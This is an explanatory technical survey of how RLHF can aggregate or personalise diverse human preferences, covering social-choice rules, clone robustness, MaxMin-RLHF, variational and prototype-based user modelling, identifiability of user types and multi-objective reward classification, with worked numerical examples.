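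Suppose instead that the minority's values were 3, 8 and 5, three points higher than in the table. All the averages would rise by 1.2, leaving B ahead. But the worse-off type would now get 1 from A, 0 from B and 0.7 from C, so the max-min rule would switch to A. The max-min rule needs comparable levels, meaning that we can tell which person is worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction between the two rules. The Borda count needs neither kind of comparison because it uses only rankings.

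### When choices reveal some strength of preference

People are often less consistent when they care less, so their choices give the pooled model some indirect information about how strong their preferences are. If people chose according to the Bradley–Terry formula with the values in the table, the majority would pick A over B only 73% of the time, while the minority would pick B over A 99% of the time. The Borda counts would then be 42% for A, 57% for B and 51% for C, so pooling would favour B, which also has the highest average value.

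This correction is unreliable. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example that amounts to offering only A and B and raising the majority from 60% to 70%. A then wins slightly more than half of the comparisons. It would still do so if the minority valued B at 5,000, because they already choose B nearly every time.

Aouad and colleagues also worked out how much weight each person has in pooled training, assuming that the reward model adds up features of an answer and that the differences in those features between answers follow a bell curve. A person's weight is the average of p × (1 − p), where p is their probability of choosing one answer over the other. People with firmer preferences therefore have less weight per unit of preference. Someone who picks each answer half the time has a weight of 0.25, and someone who picks the same one 99% of the time has about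 0.01.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how bad the result can get. It defines a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average reward divided by the average the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. In the example with fully consistent choices, picking A instead of B gives a ratio of 2.0 / 0.6, or about 3.3. The paper puts everyone's values on a scale from 0 to 1 and uses η to measure how consistently people choose what they value more. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about η/2, so at η = 10 even the best method can end up with about a fifth of the achievable average. Pooled training has a distortion of at least about η when η is large, and the distortion can grow exponentially with η if the policy must also stay close to its starting model.

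*Nash learning from human feedback* reaches the η/2 limit. It trains a policy to do as well as possible against its toughest rival:

max over π, min over π′, of P(people prefer π's answer to π′'s answer)

This is useful when majority preferences form a cycle. If three equal groups rank three answers X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X and Z–X–Y, two thirds of people prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. Nash learning would give each answer a third of the time. Its better worst case doesn't help in the running example with consistent choices, because A beats both rivals and Nash learning also picks A every time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists Nash learning, max-min training and personalisation among the methods that make the choice of rule more explicit, but notes that some of their links to social choice theory are not yet settled practice.

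### Near-duplicate answers can change the winner

The Borda count depends on which answers are in the data and how often people see them. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues tested this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much different groups valued each option, then varied how often each option appeared in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top option on 136 of them.

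Language models make this problem worse because they often write the same answer in slightly different words. In the version of the example with Bradley–Terry choices, B has a higher Borda count than C, 57% to 51%. Adding three paraphrases of A makes C the winner, because C beats A 61% of the time and B beats A only 56% of the time. C's Borda count rises to 57.0% and B's falls to 56.3%, although nobody's preferences have changed.

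Voting theorists call such duplicates *clones*. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that standard reward-model training is vulnerable to them and proposes giving less weight to answers that closely resemble others. The method represents answers as points in a space where similar answers lie close together. An answer's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data, and each comparison is weighted by the product of its two answers' weights. If the four versions of A share the weight that A had alone, B leads again.

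Procaccia and colleagues proved that, with these weights, adding a copy changes the rewards by an arbitrarily small amount if the copy is close enough. Their proof assumes that people choose between near-duplicates about 50/50. If everyone reliably picked the slightly better of two copies, adding a slightly worse copy of C would give C easy wins that the weights would not fully cancel. The method also depends on the space's measure of similarity, so developers still have to decide which answers count as close, as Halpern and colleagues point out.

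Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on text by having GPT-4o mini write descriptions of Paris and play three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Ordinary training gave romance the highest reward on the original data, but art the highest after they added clones. With the weights, adding clones hardly changed the rewards. The test used one prompt, simulated annotators and deliberately unbalanced answers, so it shows that clones can change the result but not how often they do in real datasets.

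### The case for the average

Many economists favour averaging because of a theorem John Harsanyi published in 1955. If individuals and society all choose consistently under risk, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Shirali and colleagues also argue that a rule should depend only on what comparisons can show. Adding three points to all the minority's values doesn't change the gaps between them, so the comparisons stay the same, and a well-defined rule should pick the same answer as before. The researchers proved that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums pass this test, and equal weight for each person is the natural choice among them. Max-min fails because it switched from C to A when the minority's values rose by three points. A defender of max-min can reply that if choices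 don't show who is worse off, developers should find out some other way. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

The main objection to the average is that nobody can calculate it from anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues proved this for any smooth model of choice, including Bradley–Terry, and Procaccia and colleagues showed that the error can be arbitrarily large even with two people and two answers. The average is also morally worrying because it can cater to the people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous. For example, under the average-reward rule, 1% of users who valued B at 200 would outweigh everyone else.

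Aouad and colleagues address the first objection for cases where disagreement is symmetric, meaning that deviations above and below the average value are equally likely. The majority's choice on each pair then matches the average preference. Their *sign estimator* therefore trains a model to predict which option is chosen, ignoring the size of the predicted gap between the two. On simulated people modelled on real ones, it ranked pairs differently from the true average 8% of the time, compared with 12% for standard training. But disagreement in the running example is lopsided, so if people choose consistently, the sign estimator would follow the 60% who prefer A to B rather than the average preference.

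With more information about annotators, developers can recover the average exactly. Shirali and colleagues ask one person of each type about the same pair and keep only unanimous verdicts. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds that one person prefers B to A are exp(difference in value), and the odds of a unanimous vote for B rather than A are the product of the individual odds. For three people from the majority and two from the minority, that gives

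exp(3 × (−1) + 2 × 5) = exp(7)

Dividing the 7 by five people gives 1.4, which equals the gap between B's average of 2.0 and A's of 0.6. However, this method discards most of the data, because these five people would agree only about 2% of the time. Shirali and colleagues also proved that, with more than three types, any method that trains the policy directly on comparisons and reliably finds the best policy for the average must discard every disagreement. Developers who want to use all the data can train a reward model for each type and average the scores.

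Their test on language models used real prompts and answers but artificial preferences. They relabelled Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data for three types of user, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. Then they trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and checked how often it ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the true average reward.

| | Anonymous comparisons | Unanimous verdicts only |
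|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| Policy trained with DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% |

The gain of 4.3 points is real but modest. Unanimity was easy to get in the simulation because Shirali and colleagues redrew the three types' choices on each pair until all three agreed, which would be tedious with real people. Length is also an unusually easy preference to learn, since a program can measure it exactly.

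### Protecting the worse-off group

The max-min rule appeals to people who think a majority's small conveniences should not cost a minority something important. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned it into a training method:

max over π, min over user types u, of the average of r_u(answer) − β × (KL penalty)

Here r_u is the reward model for type u. At each step, the algorithm updates the policy to raise the reward of the type whose average reward is currently lowest. The method needs a separate reward model for each type and finds the types by clustering annotators.

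Because the objective concerns averages, the policy can vary its answer instead of settling on one compromise. In the running example, ignoring the KL penalty, it would write A 57% of the time and C 43%. Each type would average 0.87, more than the 0.7 that C alone guarantees.

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2 to write film reviews for a simulated population in which 80% wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. Because the two preferences were compatible, the experiment did little to test how to divide losses between groups whose preferences conflict.

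The larger experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2, and three pairs of opposing preferences from the P-SOUPS data, with GPT-4 as the annotator. Every experiment had two groups of users. On the first pair, a pooled reward model trained on groups of equal size was 67% accurate for one group and 70% for the other. When one group had ten times as many users, the model was 72% accurate for the larger group and 42% for the smaller one, worse than guessing.

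The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging from each group's point of view, preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. The second figure is for the group that was smaller in the unequal data.

| Pair of preferences | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, ten to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| Second | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
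| Third | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF raised the smaller group's win rate by 10 to 15 points over a model trained on pooled data with a ten-to-one split, with no visible loss for the larger group. But MaxMin-RLHF was itself trained on evenly split users, so the fairer comparison is with the pooled model trained on equal groups, and its advantage over that model is usually 1 to 3 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The experiments are better evidence that pooling unequal groups hurts the smaller one than that the max-min rule itself helps.

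The rule's main weakness is that it ignores group size. If the majority in the running example grew from 60% to 99%, max-min would still pick C over A, even though the average reward would be about 0.71 for C and 0.99 for A. A tiny group that no answer pleases could control the policy completely. Reward model errors also matter more when there are many groups, because the algorithm may keep optimizing for whichever group's model happens to score too low.

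Siththaranjan and colleagues developed a related cautious method that does not need groups. Their *distributional preference learning* gives each answer a range of possible scores, so developers can judge the answer by a score near the bottom of its range. They trained reward models on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the cautious version. Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%.

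### Separate answers for separate people

All these rules assume that everyone must get the same answer. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that this is often unnecessary. In the running example, giving A to the majority and B to the minority would produce an average reward of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, more than any single answer would. The worse-off type would get 1, which is also more than it would get under the best max-min policy. Nobody would have to compare one person's values with another's. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a personalisation benchmark.

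The argument for personalisation is strongest for matters such as tone, length and technical depth, where one user's answer has little effect on anyone else. It is weaker when an answer affects other people. For example, a personalised reply might satisfy a manager who wants help to avoid hiring women, but it would harm the women who apply. Critics also worry that a detailed profile would make users easier to manipulate, that people would hear mostly what they already believe, and that nobody could audit a system that behaves differently for everyone.

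Gârbacea responds with "bounded personalization", in which style can vary freely and value-laden topics need safeguards, such as letting users see and correct their profiles. Factual accuracy and protection from harm stay the same for everyone. This answers the worry about harm to others reasonably well, but somebody has to decide where the boundaries lie, and people disagree about that too. A personalised system therefore still needs a rule for combining preferences on the questions it does not personalise.

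Personalisation also depends on recognising each user's type. If the system in the example guesses a user's type correctly with probability q and otherwise gives them the other type's favourite, the average reward is 2.6 × q. At 70% accuracy the average is 1.82, which is less than the 2.0 from giving everyone B. Personalisation gives a higher average only if the system identifies more than 77% of users correctly.

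## How does a system find user types that nobody has labelled?

A system can tailor its answers to different people only if it can tell who wants what. Developers can ask people for their type if they know which types exist. Often they don't, because cultural, political and geographical factors shape preferences in ways that are hard to anticipate (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025, *DPO with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*). The system can instead infer the types from people's comparisons of answers.

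### Guessing one person's type

Suppose there are two equally common types, and each already has a reward model. A new person makes three comparisons. The type 1 model gave probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to the choices this person made, and the type 2 model gave them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the person is type 1 after the first comparison is

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%

After all three, the probabilities for each type multiply to 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336 and 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the chance is

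0.336 / (0.336 + 0.1) = 77%

The calculation works only if the same person made all three comparisons. A dataset therefore has to record which judgements came from the same person, but it doesn't need anyone's name, age or country.

This person's choices happened to fit type 1 well. Across all users, picking the likelier type after three comparisons is right only about 70% of the time, and using the first comparison alone is almost as accurate. The other two change the result only when someone picks the option type 1 users tend to prefer in the first comparison but not in either of the others. Three comparisons as informative as the first would raise accuracy to 77%, so the choice of questions matters as well as their number.

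### Alternating between people and reward models

Usually the reward models don't exist yet. Training them requires knowing who belongs to which type, and finding the types requires the reward models. *Expectation-maximisation* (EM) gets round this by starting with a guess and improving each half in turn. The clustering step of MaxMin-RLHF, the method that protects the worse-off group, is a simple version:

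1. Start with one reward model for each group.
2. For each person, multiply the probabilities that a group's model gives to all of that person's choices. Put the person in the group with the highest product.
3. Retrain each group's model on the comparisons of the people now in that group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.

The person in the example would be assigned entirely to group 1, and the next round of training would ignore the 23% chance that this was a mistake. Standard EM accounts for this uncertainty by counting the person's comparisons 77% towards the first model and 23% towards the second. In both versions, each round fits the data at least as well as the last, but the process can settle on a poor grouping if it starts badly. For instance, if the two models start out identical, nothing in the procedure will make them differ.

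Chakraborty and colleagues ran this step on 60 of their GPT-4-simulated users, 30 from each group. After the fourth round, every user was in the right group for all three pairs of preferences. This shows that the procedure can work, but the conditions were easy because GPT-4 was following one of two opposing instructions and the researchers had told the algorithm that there were two groups.

EM-DPO, by Chidambaram and colleagues, applies the same alternation to direct preference optimisation. It finds the user types while training a policy for each.

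### A hidden variable in place of groups

People may not fall into a few neat groups. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning (VPL), which describes each person by a list of numbers, z. VPL trains one reward model that takes both an answer and a z, so changing z changes which answers score well.

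Nobody observes z, so a second network, the *encoder*, estimates it from several comparisons by the same person. Its output is a bell-shaped distribution over possible values, which is wide when the comparisons reveal little and narrow when they reveal a lot. Training maximises the average over people of

log P(choice | answers, z) − KL(q(z | the person's comparisons) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution and p(z) is a fixed starting distribution, the same for everyone. The first term favours values of z that help predict what the person chose. The second penalises the encoder for moving away from the starting distribution, so it should move only as far as the person's comparisons justify. This is the continuous version of the two-type calculation. Computing the probability of every possible z exactly would take far too long, so the encoder learns to approximate the result in one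 step. The system can handle a new user without retraining by feeding a few of their comparisons into the encoder.

Comparisons don't fix the scale of anyone's rewards. Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z could give rewards of vastly different sizes, which made it hard to train one policy for everybody. They therefore replace an answer's raw reward with the average probability that the person would prefer that answer to others in the data. This average always lies between 0 and 1 and amounts to a Borda count for a single person.

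Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users built from UltraFeedback's ratings. In the first test, one user always chose the more helpful answer and the other the more honest one. With GPT-2 as the underlying model, VPL predicted 74.8% of choices correctly, compared with 49.8% for a pooled model. With Llama 2, the figures were 76.4% and 47.2%. The pooled model was bound to fail this test because they had removed the pairs on which the users agreed. Distributional preference learning also did no better than guessing, since it estimates how widely people's rewards vary but not where a given person falls. With four types of user, VPL's accuracy dropped to 61.5%, while the pooled model scored 53.5%.

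In these tests the encoder received two to eight comparisons from each person, drawn from a fixed set of questions. VPL still beat the pooled model when Poddar and colleagues reversed a quarter of those answers, and more comparisons per person made it more resistant to such errors. When they reversed half the answers, which leaves no information about the person, accuracy fell to that of the pooled model.

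The encoder produces an estimate of uncertainty about z, so it can also help choose which questions to ask. Poddar and colleagues picked the set of comparisons expected to reveal the most about z. In simulated robot tasks, this performed as well as choosing questions at random, with half as many questions. They did not try it on language models.

### Ideal points and user vectors

*PAL* (2024) takes a geometric approach. A network f turns each answer into a point in space, each person has an *ideal point* a in the same space, and the person prefers whichever answer lies closer to it. The quantity to compare is the squared distance

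‖f(answer) − a‖²

Learning a separate ideal point for everyone would take a lot of data. PAL instead learns a small number, K, of *prototypes* that everyone shares, and builds each person's ideal point as a weighted average of them:

a = w₁ × p₁ + … + w_K × p_K

Suppose the space had a single dimension, length, with prototypes at 50 and 250 words. Someone with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 would have an ideal of 100 words, and would prefer an answer of 120 words to one of 200. Once the prototypes are set, the system only has to learn each new person's weights. A person's ideal can also differ from both prototypes, whereas MaxMin-RLHF would have to put someone with an ideal of 100 words in either the 50-word or the 250-word group.

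The choice of distance affects which preferences PAL can represent. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) includes a version of PAL that multiplies each of the answer's coordinates by the matching coordinate of the ideal point and adds up the results. If length were the only coordinate, this score would keep rising or keep falling with length, so the model could not represent a user who likes medium-length answers best. The network f can avoid this limit by placing medium-length answers in a direction of their own, but it has to learn to do so.

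P-DPO, which Xinyu Li, Zachary Lipton and Liu Leqi published in 2024, drops the prototypes and gives each user a learned vector, or *embedding*, e. The vector goes into the language model along with the prompt, and the reward in DPO's formula becomes

β × log(π(answer | prompt, e) / π₀(answer | prompt))

Training adjusts the policy and the vectors together until these rewards predict each user's choices. Users who make similar choices tend to get similar vectors, even though nobody has defined any groups. However, the vectors are learned during training, so a new user doesn't have one. VPL avoids this by training an encoder that can calculate a vector for anyone.

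### Features shared between groups

Dividing people into groups leaves small groups with little data. SharedRep-RLHF, from Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, addresses this problem, though it doesn't find the groups. It assumes that developers know who belongs where, or have already run a clustering step such as MaxMin-RLHF's. The reward of an answer for group u is

φ(answer) · (B × w_u)

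where φ is the list of numbers that a frozen language model produces for the prompt and answer. The matrix B extracts K features from this list and is the same for every group, so everyone's comparisons help to train it. Only the weights w_u belong to the group. They are never negative and add up to 1, so B × w_u is a weighted average of B's columns, just as a PAL ideal point is a weighted average of prototypes.

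Suppose a group supplies 10 of 1,000 comparisons. The error bound for a separate reward model is proportional to 1/√10. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a bound for SharedRep-RLHF that is proportional to 1/√1,000, which is ten times lower. This bound looks too low for very small groups, because only a group's own comparisons can reveal its weights, and a group with no comparisons could have any weights.

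The experiments compared SharedRep-RLHF with MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a separate reward model for each group. In one test, a language model solved school mathematics problems for a majority who wanted short answers and a minority who wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. Both groups also gave some weight to correct answers. The table shows the minority's average score. A policy trained on the groups' true preferences scored 0.415.

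| Minority's share of the data | Separate reward models | Shared features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing features helped when the minority was very small and hurt once it had enough data of its own, presumably because the shared features fitted the majority better. The exact point where sharing starts to hurt is unreliable, because the scores for separate models are erratic and are higher with 1% of the data than with 5%. In a second experiment, with film reviews, sharing features did better at every minority share from 1% to 20%. In both experiments the groups had something in common, which is the situation the method was designed for.

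### Two populations with the same votes

None of these methods can work if the data don't contain enough information to separate the types. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A–B–C and the other half ranks them C–B–A. In a second population, half rank them B–A–C and half C–A–B. If everyone chooses consistently, each answer beats each of the others half the time in both populations. Anonymous comparisons from the two populations therefore look the same, however many people take part.

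Yet the two populations need different treatment. B is a natural compromise in the first, where it is everyone's second choice, but the compromise in the second is A, because half the people like B least.

Two judgements from each person are enough to tell the populations apart. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in the first population, but prefers C to B in the second. A ranking of all three answers would also distinguish them, because it is three comparisons known to come from one person.

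Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015) turned this idea into an algorithm in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*. For each person, the algorithm computes each item's wins minus its losses. In the first population the resulting lists for A, B and C are (2, 0, −2) and (−2, 0, 2), and in the second they are (0, 2, −2) and (0, −2, 2). The four lists are easy to tell apart, but within each population they average to zero for every item, and a pooled model uses only those averages. The algorithm groups people with similar lists and then fits a Bradley–Terry model to each group. Wu and colleagues proved that putting a few people in the wrong group has little effect on the fitted scores.

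Under their theorem, if the numbers of people and items are similar, the comparisons needed from each person grow roughly with the square of the number of types, ignoring logarithmic factors. This result is more useful for understanding how the requirement grows than for deciding how many comparisons to collect. With two types, 10,000 people and 10,000 items, the guarantee requires about 800,000 comparisons per person. The theorem also assumes that everyone's comparisons come from the same set of items, whereas chatbot users mostly judge answers to different prompts.

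### Why the theorems seem to disagree

Raheja and Pochhi state without exceptions that pairwise choices cannot reveal hidden types, a claim that goes back to the work of Chidambaram and colleagues. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes that work more cautiously, as showing that pairwise comparisons can be insufficient without additional structure. The cautious version is easier to reconcile with a theorem pointing to the opposite conclusion.

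Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, studied populations of two types, each of which follows the Bradley–Terry formula. If s is the share of type 1, and r₁ and r₂ are the two types' rewards, the proportion of anonymous votes for A over B is

s / (1 + exp(−(r₁(A) − r₁(B)))) + (1 − s) / (1 + exp(−(r₂(A) − r₂(B))))

They proved that with at least five answers, these proportions determine both types' rewards and the share s in almost every case. This holds even if no two comparisons are known to come from the same person.

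Five answers are needed because with fewer there are more unknowns than equations. With n answers, each of the two types has n − 1 unknown rewards, since adding a constant to all of a type's rewards doesn't change its preferences. The share of users in each type adds one more unknown, making 2n − 1. The data supply one proportion for each pair of answers, or n(n − 1)/2. Three answers therefore give three proportions for five unknowns, four give six for seven, and five give ten for nine. Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, so the researchers used algebraic geometry and computer algebra to show that there is only one, apart from swapping the names of the types.

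"Almost every case" excludes exceptions such as two types with identical rewards, where any split of users between them fits equally well. Populations close to an exception are a practical worry, because the theorem assumes that the proportions are known exactly, and separating types that differ only slightly could take a very large number of votes.

The positive and negative results therefore rest on different assumptions. The theorem does not cover the populations ranking A, B and C, because there are only three answers and each person always makes the same choice between any two. More generally, the theorem gets its extra information from the exact shape of the Bradley–Terry curve. If real people choose according to a slightly different curve, the equations may give the wrong types. Zhang and colleagues explain that most earlier positive results relied on richer data, such as several comparisons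 from one person or complete rankings. Fang and colleagues call these mixtures "notoriously difficult to analyze", and even the 2022 theorem covers only two types.

For chatbots, linked judgements are the safer basis for finding user types, because preference datasets seldom contain votes on all ten pairs of five answers to one prompt. A reward model connects different prompts through the features it learns, which might make up for some of the missing votes, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

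### Lasting disagreement or indecision

Before looking for types, it would help to know whether there are any. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) ask how much we can learn from the votes on a single question without Bradley–Terry or any other formula. A 50/50 split could come from two opposed camps, from people who waver, or from people who have no preference but had to choose. The first case calls for personalisation, the second for averaging out the noise, and the third for asking a better question or letting people abstain. Saravanan and colleagues proved that no analysis of anonymous forced choices can reliably tell these cases apart.

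Asking some people the same question twice helps. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, each person has an average answer over many repetitions. The variance of these averages between people measures lasting disagreement, and it equals

2 × (how often two different people disagree − how often one person disagrees with themselves)

On a question that splits 50/50, two different people disagree half the time. If individuals change their own answer 10% of the time when asked again, lasting disagreement is 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8, close to the maximum of 1. If they change it half the time, lasting disagreement is zero and there are no types to find on that question. Adding a "no preference" button can separate people who waver from people with no preference, which repeating the question can't do.

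The formula assumes that the second answer is independent of the first once the person's type is fixed. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will look more decided than they are, so the two questions should be some time apart.

Saravanan and colleagues suggest repeating only a small part of the data, which is sensible given the cost. Their guarantee requires about 15,000 repeated pairs and 61,000 single judgements to choose correctly between personalising, averaging and asking again on one question, with 95% confidence and a margin of 0.1. In their simulations, where margins were somewhat wider, 512 single judgements and at most 64 repeats were enough, plus the same number of judgements with a "no preference" option.

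### How many types?

Most of the methods leave the number of types to the developer, or replace it with another number that the developer has to choose.

| Method | How it describes a person | What developers set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | Member of one group | Number of groups |
| VPL | Hidden variable inferred from comparisons | Length of the list z |
| PAL | Weighted mix of prototypes | Number of prototypes |
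| P-DPO | Learned vector | Length of the vector |
| SharedRep-RLHF | Member of a known group | The groups and the number of shared features |

Chakraborty and colleagues set the number of groups to two, the correct number. Wu and colleagues' algorithm also needs the number of groups in advance. Mukherjee and colleagues used two shared features for film reviews and 16 for mathematics.

Choosing too few groups recreates the pooled model's problem inside any group that combines different types. For example, if three equally common types want short, medium and long answers, an algorithm might put the first two in one group. That group's votes would split evenly between short and medium answers, so its reward model would learn to score them equally. Comparisons between medium and long answers wouldn't reveal the mistake, because both types prefer medium.

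Splitting users into too many groups wastes data. If 60 people of a single type make 20 comparisons each, one reward model can learn from all 1,200. If the system splits them into four groups, each group's model has only about 300 comparisons, and its random errors are roughly twice as large. The groups might also look convincing, because the algorithm would have sorted people by accidental patterns in their choices. VPL seems less prone to this problem. When Poddar and colleagues trained it on data with only one type of preference, it performed as well as an ordinary reward model.

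To choose the number of groups, researchers can assign people to groups using some of their comparisons, then test how well the groups predict the rest. If adding a third group improves those predictions, that group reflects something real about its members. Fit to the training data isn't enough to choose the number, because the best possible fit never gets worse when another group is added.

Even that check needs enough judgements from each person. For example, one population might have two types of people, where half choose A 80% of the time and half choose it 20% of the time. Another might have three types, where 18% always choose A, 18% always choose B, and 64% choose at random. If everyone answers three times, both populations give the same results, with 26% choosing A every time, 26% choosing B every time, and the rest mixed. A difference appears only with the fourth answer, when 15%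 of the first population and 24% of the second have chosen each option twice.

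## How well can a reward model classify kinds and strengths of preference?

Unlike user types, objectives have names, so developers can label answers with them and train a reward model to predict the labels. *MOSLIM* (Zhang, Jiang and Yang, 2025) used a reward model that sorts answers into classes such as "helpfulness, strength 4" instead of scoring them. This reward model was then used to train a single policy whose prompt specifies the desired objectives and strengths. The reward model classified objectives well but strengths poorly, and even the good result is hard to interpret because of how the data were put together.

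### A separate output for each objective

MOSLIM replaces the last layer of a language model with three *heads*, one each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each head produces a raw number z for every strength class and converts these numbers into probabilities:

P(class j) = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

If the helpfulness head produces 0, 0, 1, 2 and 1 for strengths 1 to 5, the probabilities are about 7%, 7%, 18%, 50% and 18%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct strength, so it is 0.7 if the correct strength is 4 and 1.7 if it is 5.

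MOSLIM's combined loss joins the outputs of all the heads into one list, so the class probabilities appear to sum to one across all heads rather than within each head. The model then has to predict which objective an answer was labelled for as well as how strongly the answer meets it. *IntelliAsk* (2026) describes a similar reward model, for judging research questions, that calculates a separate loss for each head and adds the losses up, so each head only has to grade answers on its own objective.

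### From classes to one reward

Policy training needs a single number. The prompt names a strength for each objective the user cares about, and MOSLIM takes the output p that the matching head gives for that strength. It then combines the objectives:

reward = (1/k) × the sum over objectives of m × (p − average) / spread

Here k is the number of objectives, and m is 1 if the prompt names the objective and 0 if it doesn't. The average and spread (standard deviation) are running figures recorded while the reward model was training.

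Suppose a prompt specifies helpfulness 5 and full harmlessness. The helpfulness head gives strength 5 a probability of 0.5. The average is 0.3 and the spread is 0.1, so helpfulness contributes (0.5 − 0.3)/0.1 = 2. The harmlessness head gives 0.9, with an average of 0.8 and a spread of 0.2, so harmlessness contributes (0.9 − 0.8)/0.2 = 0.5. Honesty contributes nothing, so the reward is 2.5/3, or about 0.83.

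The policy gets the highest reward by matching the requested strength, even if the request is for a mediocre answer. Standardising the scores puts a five-step objective and a two-step one on the same scale but, as in RiC, exaggerates small differences on any objective whose scores barely vary.

To train the policy, Zhang, Jiang and Yang took 34,000 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They added a short prefix to each prompt, listing one to three randomly chosen objectives with random strengths. They gave the prefix only to the policy, because the reward model had learned from prompts without one. All the preference training happens at this stage, so developers can start from an existing model.

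### Four sets of categories

Zhang, Jiang and Yang trained reward models with 7, 57 and 72 billion parameters on four versions of the data, which divided the same ratings into different numbers of strength levels. The first column below lists the number of levels for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Each pair of percentages gives accuracy on type, then on strength.

| Strengths | Categories, as the paper counts them | Guessing among them | 7B | 57B | 72B |
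|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2 | 4 | 25% | 92% / 92% | 94% / 94% | 97% / 96% |
| 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 12.5% | 89% / 66% | 89% / 71% | 94% / 72% |
| 3, 3, 2 | 18 | 5.6% | 86% / 47% | 87% / 52% | 91% / 55% |
| 5, 5, 2 | 50 | 2% | 87% / 29% | 89% / 36% | 89% / 38% |

In the first row, helpfulness and honesty have only one strength each, so only harmlessness has strengths to tell apart. The 92% for strength is therefore close to a second measurement of type. The second row is the first real test of grading, and the fall that needs explaining there is from 66% to 29% for the smallest model and from 72% to 38% for the largest.

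The paper's category counts make guessing look worse than it is. The 4 in the first row is a sum of labels (1 + 1 + 2), while the other counts are products, such as 5 × 5 × 2 = 50. No answer in the data has ratings for all three objectives, so most of those 50 combinations never occur. Guessing would be right 4% of the time (1 in 25) if the helpfulness and honesty grades must both be correct, and 20% (1 in 5) if each grade counts separately. The paper doesn't say which measure it used, so its 29% accuracy could be about seven times as good as guessing or only about one and a half times.

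On the less favorable reading, guessing gives 50%, 33% and 20% in the last three rows, if we leave out harmlessness, which always has two strengths. The 7B model then closes 32%, 21% and 11% of the gap between guessing and perfect accuracy, and the 72B model closes 44%, 32% and 23%. Finer grading is therefore harder even after allowing for the larger number of classes. Guessing may also be too low a baseline. If 30% of the answers in the last row had the same grade, a program that always chose that grade would beat the 7B model there, and the paper doesn't report how common each grade is.

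### Near misses

Exact accuracy is a harsh measure for ordered grades because it penalizes mistaking a 4 for a 5 as much as mistaking a 1 for a 5. MOSLIM's loss also ignores the distance between grades, since it depends only on the probability of the correct class.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, build the order into the model. They used the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, in which people rated how much better one answer was than another on seven levels from −3 to +3. Their reward model calculates the reward gap s between two answers, as usual, and learns thresholds that divide the gaps into levels:

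P(the gap is rated below threshold t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − s)))

If the thresholds are −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5, and the gap is 2, the most likely level is +1, with a probability of 46%, and the levels on either side have 22% each. Even a model that estimated the gap exactly would predict the right level less than half the time, but it would be within one level 91% of the time.

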